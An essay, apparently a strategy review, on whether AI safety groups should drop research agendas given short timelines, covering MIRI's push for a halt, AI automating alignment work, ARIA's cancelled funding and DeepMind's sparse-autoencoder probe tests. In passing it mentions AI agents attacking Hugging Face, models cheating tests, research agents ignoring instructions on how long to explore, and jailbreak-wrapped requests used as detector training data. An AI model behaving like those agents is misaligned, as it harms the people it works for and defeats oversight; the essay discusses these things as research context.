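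The reasoning is valid, and if near-term work is completely worthless, it holds for any timelines that leave some chance of a late deadline. The difficulty is the assumption that near-term work is worthless. For example, a long-term project might have a 25% chance of success if the deadline is twenty years away and none if it is five years away, while a near-term project is useful only if the deadline is five years away. The table shows what chance of success the near-term project would need, given the five-year deadline, to match the long-term one.

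| Probability of a five-year deadline | Overall chance for the long-term project | Success rate the near-term project needs |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% |

Someone who is 90% sure of the early deadline should make the long-term bet only if near-term work has less than a 2.8% chance of succeeding. For someone who is 98% sure, the threshold is about 0.5%. The argument is therefore most fragile for the people it is meant to persuade, because the shorter their timelines, the more certain they have to be that nothing quick could work. Few people can tell a 0.5% chance from a 3% chance in a field this young.

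A commenter on the post similarly objected that nobody could justify confidence that near-term approaches are useless, because people had done almost no work on them. The post's writer doesn't hold the pessimistic view either, and recommends funding a variety of projects. The argument also doesn't apply to MIRI, which thinks that one near-term approach, an international halt, has a small chance of working.

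### A verdict that policy could reverse

MIRI wrote in its January 2024 update that it had become less hopeful that alignment research would succeed in time unless policy could give researchers more years. It was therefore claiming that the deadline is too early, and it hoped to delay it.

MIRI has kept to this position. In December 2024, it wrote that its own research and the wider field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international effort to suspend frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024). Its technical governance team later drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that the halt last until AI development can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and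 misuse.

In 2026 MIRI still said on its website that alignment was "not on track" to be solved before companies build smarter-than-human AI, and called for AI development to stop until it is solved. MIRI's work now reflects this view. Its June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), lists a recent op-ed asking the US government to lead a global halt and six new papers by its governance team. MIRI forecast a budget of about $8 million for 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for a research category that covers most of the governance work. It still supported "a small amount" of alignment research in-house.

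The condition can change the decision to stop. Agenda A in the numerical model had a 2% chance of success with a five-year deadline and a 25% chance with a twenty-year one, and its group needed at least 5% to continue. Suppose the group is certain that the deadline is five years away without government intervention and twenty years away with it. The agenda is then worth continuing if the chance of intervention is above 13%. MIRI thinks a halt is unlikely, but "unlikely" could mean 3%, which would justify stopping, or 20%, which would justify continuing.

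Alternatives to research can also be too slow. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and thinks that in many scenarios only a pause or aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months would avoid catastrophe. By that standard, most of the plans of non-technical people in AI safety will also pay off too late. Jurkovic recommends pressing AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or lobbying California, and would turn to the federal government only after an incident roughly ten times worse than the summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. On this timeline, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate would come too late, as would a theorem that takes five years to prove. If MIRI's deadline is as close as Jurkovic's, its own main strategy may also be judged too slow.

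### What the verdict means for other people

The claims about the remaining work that are used to argue it is too late can give a researcher with longer timelines a reason to start immediately. Suppose they expect AGI in 2050 and accept Soares's illustrative figure of 25 years of sequential work. If they started today, they would finish in 2051, close to when they expect AGI.

Researchers who disagree about the deadline may also find fewer colleagues than they hoped. One commenter thought that MIRI had done harm by "giving up", because it demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. Another replied that people should do what they think works, and shouldn't pretend to believe in a plan so that others will try it. That seems right, but a respected group's verdict can still slow the field down and so be partly self-fulfilling. Researchers who disagree about the deadline should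 therefore discount some of the gloom that follows such an announcement.

People who share MIRI's timelines have accepted only one of the four premises. They still have to decide whether a shorter route exists and whether their partial results would be useful to anybody. They also need something better to do, and few of them have MIRI's well-known spokespeople or its audience in Washington. Jurkovic, whose timelines are shorter than the ones MIRI reported, still wants some people working on alignment and control, especially for the first AI systems that automate research, in case superintelligence arrives soon. Short timelines are a much better reason to drop a fifteen-year theory programme than a six-month project that an AI company could use next year.

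Even when an agenda is judged unable to succeed in time, people trying to delay the deadline still need its research to continue. In the example above, the extra fifteen years raise the chance of success from 2% to 25% only if somebody does research during them. According to MIRI, even Anthropic, which is building the systems that MIRI wants to stop, made this connection in June 2026, when it said that an option to slow or pause frontier AI would let alignment research "keep up". In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) argued over how to divide money and effort between alignment research and slowing AI, and found that their positions converged a good deal.

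A pause also has to end at some point, and MIRI expects regulators to struggle to recognise when it is safe to resume development. They would need advice from people who understand the problem, who take years to train. If everyone who wanted a pause had left research to campaign for it, rebuilding the field would take up the first years of the pause.

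## Whether AI systems can finish what people leave unfinished

When a group says that its agenda needs another fifteen years, it usually means fifteen years of work by people. AI systems may be able to do some of that work much faster. If so, a group could estimate its own pace and the deadline correctly and still be wrong to conclude that the work will come too late.

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) defended research that people alone could not make practical for decades, on the grounds that AI systems might finish it. Vladimir_Nesov assumes that AI capable of alignment research will exist for a while before AI becomes dangerous. People could then give these AI researchers even a very incomplete agenda as a prompt, and rely less on the AI's own judgement about what is worth studying. The post applies this mainly to agent foundations and decision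 theory, because work on interpretability or on controlling untrusted AI is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

The long-term bet described in the last section succeeds only if the deadline is late, but Nesov's argument could hold even if the deadline is certain to be early.

Suppose an agenda needs fifteen more years of human work, the deadline is five years away, and AI systems that can do the research will be available only in the fifth year. If people keep working for the first four years, the AI has to do eleven years' worth of research in one. If people stop today, it has to do fifteen. So their work determines whether the agenda is finished on time only if the AI is between eleven and fifteen times as fast as they are. At any other speed, the result is the same whether or not they continue. That range is narrow, so the better reason for people to continue is that their work may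 affect what the AI systems attempt and whether anyone can tell if they have succeeded.

### Whether AI researchers arrive before the danger

Several commenters on the post doubted that there would be a useful period in between. Haiku argued that any AI good enough to help would itself be misaligned and untrustworthy. Kabir Kumar thought the argument wrongly assumed that such an AI would have little agency of its own. Another commenter, TAG, replied that current systems had little. That reply was fair in April 2025, but it is much weaker now that AI agents run research projects for days with very little human help.

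Lucas Teixeira objected more generally that finishing alignment work sooner doesn't help if AI also speeds up the arrival of catastrophic systems. Suppose AI makes alignment research and the research leading to those systems ten times faster. Fifteen years of alignment work then takes a year and a half, but a five-year deadline arrives in six months, so the work still takes three times as long as the time available. An agenda that would otherwise finish too late can finish in time only if AI speeds it up more than it speeds up the research that sets the deadline.

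*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. One commenter blamed investors, saying they want AI to automate profitable research first and fear that safety measures will slow it down.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, reads the evidence more hopefully. AI became superhuman at some kinds of research before it could act autonomously across the real world, and Snider considers this unplanned order lucky for safety. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Timothy Gowers saw the same event, an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as a bad sign, and Yudkowsky had earlier named that problem as a dangerous threshold. Snider's point supports Nesov's first premise, but Snider also accepts that models able to make such leaps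 in mathematics will soon make them in AI research, so the helpful period may be short.

### Who chooses the research

In the highest-rated comment on Nesov's post, Jurkovic pointed out that an AI company's agents will pursue a direction only if the company's leaders choose it, or leave the choice to an AI system that chooses it. If the leaders don't respect an agenda, the work on it will probably be wasted. Jurkovic concluded that theorists should concentrate on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their work would reduce risk. Jurkovic also advised them to build the credentials and contacts that would get them hired to supervise large numbers of agents, and to postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes much less effort.

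John Wentworth replied that the leaders would hardly matter, because no company stays far ahead for long. If one company keeps selling access to a nearly leading model, outside researchers can use it on whatever problem they like. Teixeira answered that companies have far more computing power than outsiders, and would keep more of it for themselves once AI could automate their research. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models, for example because of the danger of cyberattacks, or sell them only to large, rich customers. If progress accelerates, outsiders who are 90 days behind could be using models as far behind the best as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

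The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI produced its October collection of mathematical results with an unreleased model, and an Anthropic employee used internal versions of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. A small non-profit could have paid that, but it couldn't have bought access to the model. This suggests that a funder who wants an unfinished theoretical agenda to survive should consider access as well as salaries. Ruthenis suggested that a company sympathetic to safety should arrange early access and share it among trusted alignment researchers with varied approaches.

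### Whether a flawed agenda is better than none

Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would probably be more useful to a future AI than no paper, but guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, and that people could be working on today's models or on governance instead. In the numerical model, Agenda A was worth 25 points with a twenty-year deadline, and its group needed 5 to continue. The group should stop if the cut is tenfold, which leaves 2.5 points, but continue if it is fourfold, which leaves 6.25. Nobody has an estimate precise enough to tell which of these cuts is right.

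Charbel-Raphaël also worried that current work on agent foundations might point in the wrong direction. Passing it on could then entrench bad ideas, which would make the partial results worse than nothing. The suggested remedy was to give future AI less material of higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification. The commenter Mis-Understandings similarly thought the most valuable things to prepare were a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it would ultimately work.

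Groups that stop working on an agenda are well placed to help an AI system continue it. They know which attempts failed and why, and can warn against ideas they no longer believe. But they have to publish what they know. MIRI kept most of the research it abandoned in 2020 private, so outsiders can't give that work to an AI system, whatever its quality.

Charbel-Raphaël suspected that researchers who had invested in theory were looking for a reason to continue, and Haiku called the argument "cope". The argument seems to let theorists carry on as before, so the suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any of the premises is false. And a theorist who took the argument seriously would have to spend less time extending the theory and more time stating its problems so that someone else could take them over. David Manheim, who strongly agreed with the post, valued slow work for a separate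 reason: even if an early form of AGI arrives soon, superintelligence might take much longer.

Choosing a good problem may be valuable in itself. The mathematician Tao (2026) warned in September that good open problems could become scarce as people and AI use them up. Anyone can invent more questions, such as the value of some very distant digit of pi, but most are too easy, too hard or too isolated for anyone to learn anything from them. If alignment is similar, a short list of well-chosen problems may be more useful to AI researchers than a long unfinished theory.

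### What AI did with open problems in mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day by running several proof-checking programs on it.

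djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked frontier models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made news by matching the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026, AI was solving dozens of open problems or helping people solve them.

These results weaken the argument that some research needs decades because each idea depends on the one before. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. An estimate at the start of 2026 that it still needed 25 years of sequential thought would have been at least 24 years too high. Soares's illustrative figure for alignment could also be too high, if the sequential parts of alignment resemble mathematics.

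They also show that an AI system may need little from the people who worked on a problem before it. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of its 372 October results. People supplied the problem, and that was often enough. Still, the model produced results for only about 9% of the problems OpenAI gave it. That rate would please a mathematician who doesn't mind which problems get solved, but an alignment group whose agenda depends on one particular theorem can't count on the model to prove it, though later models may well do better.

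Mathematical problems also come with an exact statement of what would count as a solution, which most alignment problems lack. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is what people meant to ask. Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet checked whether the formal versions of the problems matched the originals. This check takes little work for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians agree on what it says, whereas researchers don't agree on what it means for an AI system to be honest.

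Even when an AI system produces a result, people may need to understand it before they can use it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that if human mathematicians understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers, they could do many new things with them, some practical. The alternative is to let AI understand and apply the results as well. A number theorist might accept that, but alignment researchers would then be relying on AI's judgement to establish whether AI is trustworthy.

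### Research that a computer can't grade

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on questions with no exact statement to prove. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well they can be controlled, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. For each question, the agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if they were reviewing for the conference.

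Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help apart from one fix to the software that ran them. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the engineering to fail. The agents also came up with starting hypotheses much like the authors' own, but rejected them after small, weak tests. The agent working on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked for AI reviews of their drafts and usually responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats.

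This is a bad sign for anyone hoping to leave a theoretical agenda to AI. Its most important idea may fail the first few tests even if it is right, and an agent that behaves like these would drop the idea within a day.

The experiment didn't quite test Nesov's argument. The researchers deliberately avoided hinting at promising approaches, so the agents were given a research question rather than a partly completed agenda. Notes on what had been tried, and on how much evidence it should take to abandon an idea, might have prevented some of the mistakes. But the agents ignored explicit instructions on how long to explore, so such notes might not have helped much.

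Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. They planned further tests with newer models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, cite this experiment and describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. The gap is clear, but it is harder to tell whether it is growing, because that would require similar open-ended tests at several dates. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed one of the agents' papers, estimated in spring 2026 that if recent trends continued, AI would be able by mid-2027 to complete tasks of about a week unaided. Africa thought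 people might then be able to delegate open-ended experimental work. That would be soon enough to matter for many timelines, but an agent that can work for a week isn't necessarily able to judge when to abandon an idea.

### Which agendas this rescues

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes between getting AI to carry out a process that people have designed and getting it to do the research itself, including coming up with the ideas. The post expressed confidence that AI could already do a lot of the first, and much more scepticism about the second.

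*Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes a good example of the first kind, which a start-up called Resolution produced in October. Resolution works on singular learning theory, which uses the geometry of a network's loss landscape (roughly, how its error changes as its internal numbers change) to study how the network generalises. The theory relies on a theorem called resolution of singularities. A researcher worked with AI agents to write a readable overview of the proof and a 112-page plan that split it into small steps, closely following the published mathematics. One agent then directed many others, and in about a week they wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of the theory.

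The judgment that agendas like this are too slow may be out of date. But only part of the agenda is mathematics. Although a computer can check every line of Resolution's proof, people still have to judge whether anything learned from the geometry of a loss landscape would make AI safer.

ARC's agenda has a similar division. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports that it has generated many concrete technical problems over the previous 15 months or so. Researchers can test a method for estimating a network's behaviour by comparing it with random sampling, at least where sampling works, but they must judge for themselves which behaviour is worth estimating. An agenda that has reached this stage is much easier to hand over to AI systems than it was two years earlier, which is a reason for people to keep working on an agenda until it has produced concrete problems.

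*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a post from May 2026, tries to rank whole fields. It scores each one out of five for how easily people can verify its results and how much incentive AI companies have to automate it. Here are six of the ten fields, in the post's predicted order of automation.

| Field | Ease of verifying results | Incentive for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
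| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | 3 | 5 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 5 | 4 |
| AI control | 3 | 4 |
| Evaluations | 2 | 4 |
| Theoretical alignment | 1 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 |

The scores are rough guesses by someone who was just moving into the field, and some are debatable. Interpretability gets a 5 mainly because researchers can test whether a tool changes a model's outputs as intended, but the post also expects new methods to need human insight. One commenter rejected the idea that AI will automate fields in any order, arguing that AI lacks a general ability to do exploratory research and will automate every field at about the same time once it has that ability.

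Even so, the table is a problem for Nesov's argument, because agent foundations, the field it was most meant to rescue, comes last on both scores. The low incentive score matches Jurkovic's worry about company leaders, and the low verification score matches the problem Kirgis and colleagues ran into. Another commenter thought the hardest parts of alignment to automate were also the most important.

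A group with a theoretical agenda can improve its chances by working out which of its questions could become exact problems and spending the rest of its time on the concepts. If none could, the prospect of AI help is a poor reason to reverse a verdict that the group will run out of time.

### Christiano's case for thinking in advance

AI's weakness at conceptual work is also a reason for people to do that work now. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. The world would then need a new approach, and all the current work on monitoring and slowing AI would have served to give people time to find one.

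Christiano expects that time to be months or years rather than decades. A four-year delay would be very hard to achieve, and Christiano thinks it less likely than not even after dramatic evidence of danger. Careful thought would also be difficult in that period, because people would be dealing with one immediate threat after another and AI would be speeding everything up without being able to replace human judgement. AI's strategic advice and conceptual research might still be "slop", written to look good in the short term. Even a very capable AI would struggle to do a long chain of research in a few months, and people might not understand its solutions soon enough to trust them.

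Christiano thinks people should do as much of the thinking as they can beforehand. One objection is that nobody can know what to think about until they have seen how the existing methods fail. Ord's case for leaving work on specific risks until later relied on a similar idea. Christiano doubts that this applies to alignment any more. Hacking another company to get a reward and trying to take over a government are the same kind of behavior on different scales, so researchers may learn little from a model that does the second that they couldn't learn from one that does the first. Christiano also points to a 2016 post whose guess about what transformative AI would look like still reads like a good description of AI in 2026.

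That is one successful prediction, chosen by the person who made it, in a post that was also recruiting for ARC. The argument is still somewhat persuasive without it. Nesov and Christiano both want people to do foundational research before AI takes over the work, but for different reasons. Nesov expects AIs to be able to make progress and wants them to have good directions to pursue, while Christiano worries that they won't be good enough at concepts. If AI turns out to be excellent at proofs and poor at concepts, as it was for most of 2026, both arguments favour leaving the proofs to AI and the concepts to people. ARC is already acting on this and is hiring someone to automate its technical work and secure access to models and computing power.

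If AI becomes excellent at conceptual work too, and people can trust it, most of the preparation will have been unnecessary. That would be a less serious mistake than reaching the crisis without any ideas.

### ARIA's cancelled £18 million

In November 2025, ARIA stopped part of its Safeguarded AI programme because it expected AI companies to provide what it had planned to fund.

ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, had three parts. One set of teams would build mathematical tools for describing a system and proving that it behaves safely. Another would develop machine-learning systems that could use those tools, and others would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA set aside £18m for the machine-learning part and meant to give it to a single non-profit organisation. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

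David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, described what happened next in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every new frontier model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and METR's measurements showed the same pattern. Many of the abilities the £18m was supposed to produce now seemed likely to arrive soon "by default". Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that the programme would more likely than not choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped. Dalrymple quickly agreed that they should stop, and so did the chief executive.

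This is the reverse of a timeline failure. MIRI thought AI was advancing too fast for its research to be finished in time, whereas ARIA thought AI was advancing so fast that somebody else would finish this part of the work first. If the abilities had a 90% chance of arriving by the time ARIA needed them, and a dedicated team would have raised that to 92%, the £18m would have bought only two percentage points, even though the team would have been very likely to "succeed". The numerical model accounts for this only if V is the value of having the result from this group, compared with waiting for someone else to produce it.

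ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools, which had been mainly for controlling physical systems, and widened them to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents, among other things. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security, which could protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now depend on. Work on software would also produce results sooner, and the tools might improve AI because companies could use them to train models. A model can sometimes cheat on a set of tests, but it is much harder to cheat a checker that requires a proof covering every possible case.

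When ARIA announced the change, it said that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. This is true of the technical goal, but the programme had also hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that check its actions against mathematical guarantees. In its revised plan of May 2026, ARIA says that timely agreement has become less likely and that it will focus on making society more resilient instead. So the programme more or less ran out of time for one of its aims, in addition to the machine-learning work that had become unnecessary.

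The bet on machine learning looks good a year later. AI systems have since written Lean proofs hundreds of thousands and even millions of lines long, and ARIA didn't have to pay for them. Proving that a power grid's controller is safe differs from proving a theorem in number theory, but both involve finding a long argument that a computer can check.

The programme still needs people for the parts that a computer can't check. As AI takes over the search for proofs, more depends on having the right specification, the formal description of what a system must and must not do. If the specification is wrong, a controller proven to meet it could still allow a blackout. ARIA is therefore paying for research on how people can write and audit specifications. It also lists as an open question whether it can assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

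ARIA's decision was bad news for the teams that had hoped for the £18m and for anyone else training a specialised model to write proofs. It was more encouraging for researchers working on specifications, because what people ask AI to prove matters more as it gets better at proving things.

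## Work better left to another group, or to fewer people

ARIA dropped its machine-learning project because it expected AI companies to produce the same abilities anyway. A group can also have good reason to leave an agenda to a team that is worse at it.

### Which group gives up less

Suppose two research groups each have a year. Group 1 can produce 10 units of work on an agenda or 30 units of other useful work. Group 2 can produce 6 units on the agenda or 9 elsewhere. Group 1 is better at both, but it gives up 3 units of other work for each unit it adds to the agenda, while Group 2 gives up only 1.5. Group 2 therefore has the comparative advantage in the agenda.

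If Group 2 spends the year on the agenda and Group 1 works elsewhere, they produce 6 units of agenda work and 30 units of other work. If Group 1 did the agenda work instead, it would need 60% of its year to produce the same 6 units. It could produce 12 units of other work in the remaining time, and Group 2 would add 9, for a total of 21. Leaving the agenda to the weaker group therefore yields 9 more units of other work and the same amount of agenda work.

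Whether anyone should work on the agenda depends on the agenda's value. If one agenda unit is worth 2 units of other work, Group 2 should do it and Group 1 shouldn't. If it is worth 4, both should, and if it is worth 1, neither should. So when Group 1 says only that its comparative advantage lies elsewhere, outsiders learn that it values an agenda unit at less than 3 units of other work, but not whether the value is above 1.5, which Group 2 needs to know to decide whether to take up the agenda.

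If a group drops an agenda only because its comparative advantage lies elsewhere, somebody else has reason to take up the work. The group's departure leaves a gap, and a funder who valued the work should look for another group to fill it.

The arithmetic works only if units of research add up, and they don't always. If the agenda needs a single 8-unit result within the year, Group 2's 6 units may be useless. There is also reason to be a little suspicious of this verdict, because it is the politest one to give. A group that has privately lost faith in an agenda can say its talents lie elsewhere without offending anyone who still works on it.

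A group's own members may disagree about where its advantage lies. In the dissent published with MIRI's January 2024 update, Lisa Thiergart accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pressing for regulation, but she saw research as its longer-term advantage and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers.

Thiergart proposed that MIRI move towards technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether a system meets them. MIRI's experience in Agent Foundations could supply some of the theory. Thiergart thought that government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies needed better technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. Thiergart also expected more from persuading the companies and building a scientific consensus than from new regulation in the next one to three years.

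So someone could agree with MIRI that alignment research was too slow and still side with Thiergart. They disagreed about which of the remaining jobs MIRI could do unusually well. MIRI had evidence that its public campaign was working, including Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, but that showed only that it was good at campaigning. To settle the disagreement, MIRI would also have needed to know who else could do the campaigning and the research.

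### How many people a method should keep

A field can have too many people on one approach even when each of them has picked the most promising one. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates this with chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use them. Only the toy models would have worked for this molecule, so the chemists never find its structure.

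Kitcher gives each method a return function, the chance that it succeeds if n people work on it. One version is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. In the numerical model's terms, p is like q and the part in brackets is like F. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that at most one of the two methods can succeed. If the field has N people, the best number to put on the better method is then

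(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ belongs to the better method and p₂ to the other. If the result is N or more, everyone should use the better method.

The table shows the chance that somebody finds the structure, using invented numbers: 100 chemists, k = 0.05, and p = 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for toy models.

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60% |
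| 90 | 10 | 71% |
| 72 | 28 | 81% |
| 57 | 43 | 83% |
| 0 | 100 | 30% |

With 100 chemists, the best division puts 43 on model-building, even though it is only half as likely to work as X-rays. If all 100 used X-rays, the last one would add about 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success, whereas the first model-builder would add about 1.5. In a field of only ten, everyone should use X-rays, because even the tenth person adds more there than the first model-builder would.

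A marginal verdict is advice about where the next person should work, so it stops being right once enough people have followed it. In a field where 90 chemists use X-rays and 10 build models, an X-ray chemist would be well advised to switch to building models. That remains good advice until 33 people have switched. If all 90 switch, the chance of success falls from 71% to 30%. Anyone who says an approach has too many people should therefore try to say how many it ought to have.

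Selfishness can help a field divide its researchers between methods. Kitcher supposes that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everybody using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A popular method then becomes less attractive because more people share that chance. With the numbers above, chemists who care only about the prize split 72 to 28 between the two methods. This gives the field an 81% chance of success, which is close to the best possible, compared with 60% if high-minded chemists all choose the better method.

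The result changes if a method needs a critical mass of people before it achieves much. One person who switches to it then accomplishes almost nothing, so nobody switches. Even a large field can get stuck with everyone on the same method. Kitcher points out that a laboratory director can solve this by moving the whole group at once. But a director who moves a large group may also leave too few people on the old method to make progress.

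Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway, and it turned out to be right. But Kitcher also thinks it wasn't bad that Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, after almost every other chemist had given it up. Keeping a few people on an unpromising idea can be sensible even if they usually fail.

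Other philosophers have questioned how far the model can be trusted. Michael Weisberg, describing work with Ryan Muldoon in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, says that models of this kind behave quite differently when two key assumptions are slightly weakened. That is a serious problem for the idea that ambition alone will spread researchers out, because it requires them to know roughly how likely each method is to succeed. The case for dividing a field is simpler, since it mostly requires that each extra person on the popular method adds less than the last, and that the other method has some chance of working where the popular one fails.

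Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science can also play a large part in dividing the work. Viola stresses recruitment and training because moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice. A funder who thinks an agenda is overcrowded may therefore find it easier to redirect next year's students than to retrain researchers who have spent five years on it.

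### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published results that helped persuade the team to give SAEs a lower priority. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers could not check directly whether SAEs were finding them. The team instead tested SAEs on a task with a measurable result, detecting users who were asking for something harmful.

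The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the network's internal activity at one point by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. A sparse SAE probe does the same with just a few of the SAE's features. The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar data, because it learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels. On unfamiliar data, the team thought the SAE probe might do better, because a detector made from a few genuine concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

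The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples of harmful and harmless requests to Gemma 2, a small Google model. It wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It also made some requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as asking only how many words a harmful text contained. Another 3,850 examples formed a shifted test set, which came from different sources and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

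Even on the shifted set, the ordinary linear probes scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one at least 99.9% of the time. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could fit it and handled new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted set. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

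The team wondered whether the SAEs had done badly because they had never been trained on real conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on an SAE's reconstruction of the network's activity than on the activity itself, which suggests that the SAE was losing some relevant information.

This was only one task, and afterwards the team was no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the linear probes, since "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts rather than a simple combination of a few. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because one had helped the team find a flaw in the data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, which the team noticed while preparing the data because an SAE feature that seemed to respond to question marks separated the two classes well. The team then cleaned up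 the formatting, which probably helped the linear probes too. It thought it could have found such flaws by simpler means, given more time.

The team wrote that these results alone would not have changed its direction. But other researchers had recently reported similarly disappointing results when they used SAEs to build probes, remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. The team argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they clearly beat simpler methods.

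Smith and colleagues denied that SAEs are "useless or that no one should work on them". They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, and said they might return to working on them if they had an especially important and tractable idea or someone made significant progress on the main flaws. They admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

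This is mainly a judgment about the value of additional researchers. So many people had worked on SAEs because they hoped the method would transform the rest of interpretability, and once that looked unlikely, a smaller effort made more sense. The team had also become more pessimistic about the method itself, but that doesn't imply that everyone should leave, and often the right response is to have fewer people work on it. In the chemists' example, suppose new evidence cuts the p for X-rays from 0.6 to 0.1, well below the 0.3 for toy models. The best number of X-ray chemists falls from 57 to 39, and it would fall further if the field had other good uses for them.

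The team also made it easier for others to continue the work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of trained SAEs and related tools for its Gemma models. Training these tools takes a lot of computing power, which most universities lack. In the example of the two groups, if shared tools raise Group 2's output on the agenda from 6 units to 9, it gives up 1 unit of other work for each unit of agenda work instead of 1.5.

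### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

The team announced a much larger change in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but would now choose problems that seemed important for making AGI go well and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. The researchers would try simple methods first, and would usually give an open-ended exploration about two weeks before checking whether it was leading anywhere.

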